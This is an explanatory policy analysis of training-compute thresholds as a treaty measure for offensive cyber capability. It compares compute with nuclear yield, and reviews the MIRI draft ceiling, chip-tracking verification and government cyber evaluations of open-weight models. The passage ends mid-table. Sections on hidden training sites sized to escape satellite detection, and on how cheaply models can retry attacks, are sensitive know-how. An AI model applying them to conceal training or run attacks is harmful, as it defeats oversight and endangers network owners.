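# Training compute as a measure of offensive cyber capability in international agreements

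## What training compute measures, and what nuclear yield measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have set training compute thresholds at which a developer's duties begin, and proposals for international limits on AI often use the same measure. One kind of agreement would cover models with high offensive cyber capability, meaning the ability to find and exploit software flaws and carry an attack through a network.

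An international agreement on offensive cyber capability needs a quantity to measure. Nuclear negotiators used yield, the energy an explosion releases, stated in kilotons of TNT. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests by yield. Training compute could serve a similar purpose because it is also a single number that grows with the size of the project. However, it measures the computation used to make a model, not what the model can do, whereas yield measures a bomb's explosive effect.

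### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Post-training follows, usually starting with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as worked solutions to programming problems. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely.

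For pre-training, a simple formula gives the compute to a fair approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters, those that take part in processing each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from counting the operations per token. In the forward pass, which processes the token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for 2N operations. The algorithm then works backwards through the model to compute how the error depends on the intermediate results and on the parameters. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

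DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a good worked example because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes the inputs. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2026) gives the model 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and 33 trillion training tokens. The gap between the two parameter counts comes from a design known as mixture of experts. Each layer holds 384 separate blocks of parameters, and a router sends any given token through only six of them, plus one block that all tokens share. So:

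6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

(The report's abstract gives "more than 32T" tokens for V4-Pro and a smaller sister model together; using 32 trillion would give 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.) Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 307 years for this run, and ten thousand such chips would need eleven days, but the compute is the same. The choice of N matters far more than the rounding of D. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times too much, because most of those operations never happen.

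The formula omits the computation used for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek lengthened its training sequences from about 4,000 tokens to a million. The formula also omits calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, and training that engineers discard when they roll back after an instability.

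Post-training is probably the more serious omission. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for several fields, including mathematics, coding and work as an agent, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. It then merged the specialists by distillation, which meant training one model (the student) on the outputs of more than ten others (the teachers). The pre-training estimate includes none of the compute used for this. There is a separate dispute over how much of the teachers' compute to count toward the student's total.

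These omissions matter for V4-Pro because the estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 3 percent below 10²⁵, the threshold in European law. More than 3 × 10²³ additional FLOP, from post-training or anything else that counts, would put the model over the threshold.

### The thresholds now in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which a rule begins to apply. The thresholds that governments have adopted so far all trigger duties to disclose, test or report, and none is a ceiling above which training would be illegal.

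| Instrument | Threshold | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | In force; duties on these models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency duties, with more for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency duties, with more for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
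| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations in general; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | No longer in force: President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The act counts some of the compute that the 6ND estimate leaves out. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the 10²⁶ threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A Californian official would therefore count DeepSeek's post-training, though it would have to be ten times the size of the pre-training to make a difference under the act. The threshold may also change because, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis,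 the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators on redefining which developers the act covers as the technology advances.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses revenue as well as compute. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves the label of large developer for companies with yearly revenue of at least 500 million dollars, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes the compute threshold as identical to California's, including the counting of compute used for later fine-tuning.

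Both states count all "integer or floating-point operations" equally, regardless of the length of the numbers involved. This is cruder than it looks, because chips can work with numbers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 bits, and operations on shorter numbers need less hardware. When DeepSeek compares how much computation its models need to run, by contrast, it converts the figures to "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", meaning operations on 8-bit numbers.

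Unlike the others, the rescinded federal order had a threshold for one particular kind of danger. It covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The reasoning was presumably that a model that only does biology might be dangerous in that field even if it were too small to make a capable chatbot.

No instrument in the table sets an equivalent figure for cyber capability. The federal order named automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities as a danger, and California's act lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight among its catastrophic risks, but neither attaches a number of operations to these risks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of how regulators might use such numbers, lists domain-specific thresholds as a challenge.

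Training data is likely to be one difficulty in setting a cyber threshold. Biological sequences are easy to recognise, and most language models are trained on few of them. Code, however, is in the training data of nearly every general-purpose model, so a rule for models trained on code would cover nearly all of them. DeepSeek, for example, calls mathematical and programming text "core components" of its pre-training data.

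### Why yield worked for negotiators

A kiloton is 4.184 × 10¹² joules, whatever the design or age of the bomb. Blast damage can be predicted from yield because the distance at which a blast wave still has a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. A bomb with eight times the yield produces the same pressure twice as far away. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, gives an estimated yield of 13 kilotons for the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. A bomb of 150 kilotons releases about 11.5 times as much energy and does the same blast damage out to about 2.3 times the distance.

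In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 covered explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. It kept the 150-kiloton limit for a single explosion and set a combined limit of 1,500 kilotons for a group fired in one salvo, so even a limit on energy required a rule for which explosions to count together.

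An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the earth, much as an earthquake does, and instruments in other countries record them. An analyst measures the size of a particular wave and corrects it for distance and for conditions at the station to get a seismic magnitude. The analyst then converts the magnitude into kilotons using a curve based on explosions of known yield.

For years the curve made Soviet tests look larger than they were. Seismologists had derived it from American and French tests and calibrated it for Nevada, where unusually hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on cold, old rock that transmits the waves strongly, so a Soviet test looked much larger than an equal American one. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, traced incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to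 the failure to allow for this difference. The Reagan administration made such a claim in March 1987. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200 since 1974, that could have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. It found that roughly the same number of American tests came out above the limit when analysts treated them the same way.

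Correcting for the rock removes a systematic error, but a random error remains. The State Department put the uncertainty for Soviet tests at a factor of two, so in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half and double the estimate. Most seismologists thought that newer methods would reduce the factor to about 1.5, and in Nevada they could already reach 1.3.

A factor-of-two uncertainty in measured yield was less of a problem for the treaty than it sounds, because a state that cheated could not choose which way the error would fall. With that uncertainty, a test of 300 kilotons has about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and two such tests have one chance in 1,600 of both being measured that low. The 150-kiloton limit was also far above the yields at which a state could hope to hide a test. The Office of Technology Assessment considered no method of evading the seismic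 network credible above 10 kilotons. Below that, a state might muffle an explosion inside a large cavity in salt.

The US Senate remained unsatisfied until the two countries measured tests together. At the Soviet test of 14 September 1988, seismologists could compare their estimates with hydrodynamic measurements, which derive the yield from the speed of the shock wave through the surrounding ground. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* gives a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site figures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with the ratification of the treaty in December 1990, sixteen years after its signature. Outsiders could therefore estimate yield, but agreement on the estimates required calibration and, eventually, access to the site.

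It would also be wrong to hold compute to a standard that yield never met. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the test treaties did not prevent either side from developing new types of warheads and bombs. A limit on yield restricted only the size of the explosions, but a measure can be useful even if that is all it does.

### Four tests for a yield-like measure

Four properties made yield fit for a treaty, and a measure that is to do the same work for cyber-capable AI would need them too:

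1. It tracks effect at a given date. Among the objects that exist at one time, a higher number goes with a greater power to do harm.
2. It keeps its meaning over time, so that a limit written this year still marks off the same degree of danger some years later.
3. It belongs to the object measured, and an inspector who has the object in front of him need not ask how it came to be.
4. The other side can check it.

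No physical law predicts successful break-ins from FLOP the way the cube-root law predicts blast damage from kilotons. If more compute does go with more offensive capability, that is a statistical regularity, which people have to establish by testing models. The regularity can also change over time, because AI developers work full time on getting more out of each operation, whereas a kiloton did the same damage in 1990 as in 1974.

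Training compute is harder to attribute to a finished model than yield is to a bomb. A finished model is a file of parameters. Anyone who has the file of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, can work out the number of parameters, N, but the file doesn't record the amount of training data, D. Two files of the same size may therefore have had very different amounts of training. If one of the models learned from the outputs of a third, some of the compute that made it capable was used to train that third model.

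Unlike an underground nuclear test, a training run produces no seismic waves that other governments can measure. The figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro is calculated from two numbers that DeepSeek chose to publish. A rival government could repeat the multiplication, but it would have to take the company's word for the 33 trillion tokens or ask to see its records.

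## How an agreement would use a training-compute limit

DeepSeek's self-reported figure of 33 trillion training tokens may be good enough or nearly useless, depending on how an agreement uses it. An agreement can use a compute threshold as a trigger, above which developers must declare a model, submit it to tests or accept monitoring. It can also use the threshold as a ceiling, above which nobody may train a model. A ceiling needs to be much more accurate than a trigger, which can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often.

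Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred models a year exceed a compute threshold and that five of them could break into a well-defended network. If the threshold is a trigger for testing, the developers of the other ninety-five can carry on once their models have been tested. If it is a ceiling, nobody can build those ninety-five useful models. Because a trigger places so little burden on harmless models, negotiators can set it low enough to miss few dangerous ones. A low ceiling blocks many useful models, so companies and governments will press to raise it, and each increase allows more dangerous models. A dangerous model that falls below a trigger goes untested at first, but testers can still examine it later if something else draws attention to it, whereas under a ceiling alone a dangerous model trained below the limit is legal.

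The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on nuclear tests worked as a ceiling because no test below it could have the effect of a larger one. Under a compute limit, however, a developer who wants a dangerous model can choose the data and methods that get the most capability out of the permitted compute.

### The case for compute as a trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the strongest case for compute. It starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. More capable models give more help to people who misuse them and attract more users, so more depends on their working properly. The paper gives automated hacking as an example of an ability that can be used for both good and bad purposes.

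The other arguments for using compute are practical. Compute is a number that is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. The limit is hard to evade in one sense, because using less compute with the same design and training method produces a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so the rules fall on developers who can afford to comply.

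Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about the details of counting, because the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. That is reasonable for a trigger, but under a ceiling developers would design their runs to finish just below the limit, and a factor of two would be worth disputing.

Leaving out post-training is also a bigger problem for a ceiling than for a regulatory trigger. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the scaling laws describe only pre-training and partly because fine-tuning used little compute when they wrote in 2024. It usually took about 1 percent of the pre-training compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model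 as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A regulator can allow for that by setting a lower trigger. A ceiling that ignored post-training would let anyone make those improvements while staying within the limit.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter, not as a ceiling. Regulators would use it to pick out which models to examine and to require companies to study the risks. Tests of a model's capabilities would then help determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. They would let a regulator impose precautions based on compute alone, provided it could lift them if they proved unnecessary.

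Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take the same position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, calling training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk". They compare it with capability thresholds, which name something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, and risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In their view, capability and risk thresholds can both help to decide whether a risk is acceptable, although estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide it alone. They think compute can only identify the models that need a closer look.

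Both papers are mainly about companies and their own regulators, and a regulator can order a company to submit its model for tests. Nobody has that authority over rival states. A trigger in a treaty would therefore need a tester that both sides trust with their best models, which may be harder to arrange than the threshold itself. Both sides have at least considered training compute as a measure before. Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a Chinese AI law used it as one criterion for identifying "critical AI".

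### A draft treaty with a ceiling

Several groups have nevertheless proposed ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include a numerical limit. Two would forbid training above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute, about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is almost ten times the lowest of the four ceilings and about a hundredth of the highest.

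*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft and sets the lowest ceiling. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also sets a trigger at 10²² FLOP, and runs between the two thresholds would need approval and monitoring. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

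The draft is aimed at superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It includes cyberattacks among the other dangers that a halt would reduce.

Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling because they want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. After that, governments would have to control how people use the system as well as who trains the next one. The researchers would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so they use compute as a proxy.

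They choose a low limit because "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels" and they regard a limit set too high as far worse than one set too low. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. The margin allows for improvements in training methods, which the draft also tries to stop by restricting research. As a precedent for a limit below what developers had already reached, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. They also cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, because more capable and more hazardous models have so far needed larger training runs.

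The draft addresses some of the counting problems that domestic laws leave open. It sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which covers any further training of models that predate the agreement. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. A treaty could not recall weights that had already been released, but it could forbid large modifications to them. The draft also counts operations either at their 16-bit equivalent or as performed, whichever is higher, so switching to lower-precision numbers does not reduce a developer's count.

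Negotiators could not simply borrow this ceiling for an agreement on offensive cyber capability. The draft permits continued use of existing models, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, on the grounds that they are not believed capable of destroying humanity. Breaking into networks takes much less capability. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. The stakes also affect how low negotiators could set a ceiling. A government convinced that the alternative is extinction might give up every model above 10²⁴ FLOP, but few would do so to reduce break-ins. A ceiling meant only for cyber capability would probably be higher and so permit more dangerous models.

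### Checking a declared run

Under the MIRI draft, a state would report any run above 10²² FLOP before it began. The report would include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. With that access, inspectors could check the developer's figures for N and D by reading the model's size from the code and counting the tokens in the training data.

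Inspectors would still have to check that the chips were used as the developer declared. Scher and colleagues list cameras, devices on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic as ways to do this. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared workload and compare the results. Another method is to limit a data center to slow connections between its chips. Training requires far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so the data center could serve existing models but could not practically train large new ones. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

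Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be technically sufficient for known facilities, mainly because a complete shutdown is always available as a last resort. They set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections to foreign inspectors in private data centers, which could be decisive. Less intrusive methods, such as on-chip mechanisms, are also unfinished. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress. Verification would therefore depend heavily on people at the site, at least in the early years.

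### Finding a hidden run

A state that means to cheat won't declare the run, so monitors also have to find undeclared computing sites. Data centers are easiest to recognize by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten measure their size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

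Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need 730 days to reach their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume 8-bit operations at half the chips' maximum speed. They offer the figure as reassurance, since two years is an impractically long run, and it is one reason why the draft allows groups of up to 16 such chips to remain outside monitored sites. The same assumptions give the times for larger clusters, if speed grows in proportion to the number of chips:

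| H100 chips | What an observer would see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two servers | 730 days | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

A hundred chips in a container could exceed the MIRI ceiling in under four months. A thousand could do it in 12 days, in a building that would be hard to tell from its neighbors in satellite images. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier to enforce, because a cluster too small to identify reliably from satellite images would need months or years to reach it.

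A training-compute ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be easier to evade than the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. That limit was fifteen times the 10-kiloton level above which the Office of Technology Assessment no longer considered evasion credible. A site with slightly under 10,000 H100s, just small enough to escape detection by satellite, could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly 300 times the ceiling. To get the test ban's margin, negotiators would need a ceiling of more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and nearly all of today's models would fall below it.

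Scher and colleagues would use satellites but rely mainly on tracking chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. For chips already sold, states would have 120 days to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, with the help of sales records, police powers and whistleblowers.

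Many chips already exist, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten thousand of the containers in the table. They do not think monitors could rule out even one site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately concealed it.

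Scher and colleagues admit that the 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce. Because a government might undermine its own search for chips, they propose challenge inspections, which let one side demand access to a suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the threshold will have to be lowered over time, because better training methods reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires. They conclude that as the threshold drops, the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail.

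### What inspection gives away

Each of these checks reveals more to the other side than whether a party is complying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks, takes this as a warning for AI. He argues that stronger assurance of compliance tends to expose more secrets, and that limiting the exposure brings the uncertainty back.

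A large cluster may do commercial work, intelligence analysis and military research on the same chips. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilize its computing power and which sites support its security services. Better analysis software increases this risk, because software that can detect a forbidden run in monitoring data can also extract secrets from that data, perhaps years later. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, domestic opponents of the agreement in the other state exploit the resulting doubt, and the demands for access grow.

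His argument draws on arms control history, not on a trial of AI monitoring, but an agreement on cyber capability looks like an especially bad case. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see all the training data for a monitored run. The data for a model built to attack networks would presumably include working exploits, some of which the state might be using at the time. A rival that saw them could fix the flaws they exploit. By comparison, foreign monitors could use seismic waves to estimate the size of a bomb but learned little about its design.

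Daley's own test case is less demanding. The United States and China would declare in advance any run above an agreed amount of compute and let the other side monitor it, but runs could be any size. The threshold would trigger monitoring in order to provide warning. Monitors would need to learn only whether a run had crossed the threshold, so the parties could try to build channels that reveal nothing else. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce the leakage of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture whether the approach would hold up against a state. He adds that if monitors discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. A thousand chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so monitors would have to work quickly.

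### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but in much more general terms. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

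Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump said the next day that they would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. None of these accounts mentions an amount of training compute or a limit on cyber capability, but so little has been published that the two sides may have discussed either.

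Washington meanwhile restricts China's access to computing power unilaterally. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing may therefore see a proposed limit on training compute as another such restriction, unless the limit clearly binds American companies too. The exchange on testing is an easier place to introduce a threshold. If the two governments later agree that certain models need tests before release, they will have to specify which ones, and a compute threshold is a readily available way to do so.

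## Whether models trained with more compute are better at hacking

A compute threshold can separate dangerous models from harmless ones only if, at a given date, the models trained with more compute are also better at hacking. Researchers can check this by comparing the training compute of models released within a few months of each other with their scores on the same cyber tests. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now run such tests on many of the leading models. The compute figures are harder to get. Developers of open-weight models often publish the parameter and token counts needed to estimate compute with the 6ND formula, but the companies with the strongest models keep theirs secret.

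### Government tests of open-weight models

The most useful comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It compares two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private.

AISI first gave the models 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security training, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well, overall and at each of the four difficulty levels, as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex,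 which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The same models then attacked a cyber range, a simulated network where testers count how many steps of a long attack a model completes. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

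V4-Pro therefore looks about five months behind on short tasks and more than seven months behind on a long one. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because the next step was too hard or because it could not keep a long operation going. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open-weight models sometimes lack an ability to generalize that closed models have. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Anthropic sells closed models.

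AISI's study also shows how much the cost of running a trained model can vary. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help little if the model stalls at the same step every time, but they could make up for much of a model's weakness on tasks where it sometimes succeeds.

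Weeks later, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a larger model, Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

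The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The tester tells the model where the flaw is, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can, earning partial credit for intermediate steps such as making the program crash. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the leading models.

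"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no defenders, it doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure there is a path through it. The two institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. They also call the assessment preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

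The security company Irregular found much the same pattern in its own tests of K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on short technical tasks. It was also the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of these scenarios before early 2026. In open-ended research on real software, K3 produced no confirmed result. Irregular thinks K3 trails the leading models more in its ability to keep a long operation on course and turn partial progress into a result than in its knowledge of security.

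All of this is consistent with compute driving offensive capability, since the American companies have more of it. But the scores would look the same if those companies had better data or more experience training models for long tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another explanation, that Moonshot trained K3 partly by distillation from a stronger model.

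Even among the leading models, the gap between two models depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports nearly equal scores on ExploitBench for GPT-5.5 (41 percent) and Opus 4.8 (38 percent). On a set of hard puzzles from hacking competitions, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and Opus 4.8 only 48 percent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, far ahead of both, but its 66 percent on the puzzles was slightly below GPT-5.5's score, a difference within the margin of error. Training compute is a single number for each model, so it could not predict the gaps on both tests even if the numbers were known.

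### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

The best-known argument that hacking ability does not depend on a model's size also concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations. The company reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. An attacker could use the FreeBSD flaw to take complete control of certain machines over a network.

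AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, gave the same code to much smaller models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, reports that all eight recognized the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters. Fort concludes that cyber capability is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with a model's size, price or generation.

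Fort's other tests support the claim that rankings change from task to task. An old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, was much harder to see because it depends on subtle arithmetic. The larger gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained it fully in one answer, but Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrongly classified the code as secure. AISLE also gave more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but is safe. Gpt-oss-20b classified it correctly, while gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did not. This result comes from a single snippet, which AISLE first used in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 has since passed the test.

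In the FreeBSD test, AISLE showed each model only the function that contained the flaw, explained how the function fitted into the system, and asked for a security assessment. In some tests the prompt also hinted at what to consider. The models had no tools and ran no code. Fort states these limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

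A reader then tried the repaired version of the function on gpt-oss-20b, and the model still reported a flaw. When AISLE repeated the check on six models, three times each, only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 wrongly reported a flaw in every run. The eight-out-of-eight result is therefore little evidence that those three models can find flaws, because they report one whether or not it is there.

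Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another company that sells code-scanning software, tested how much the isolation had helped. Semgrep asked five models to find the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in the single function, and ran each test eight times. For the FreeBSD flaw, the models named it as their main finding this often:

| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
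| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | At most 4 of 8 |

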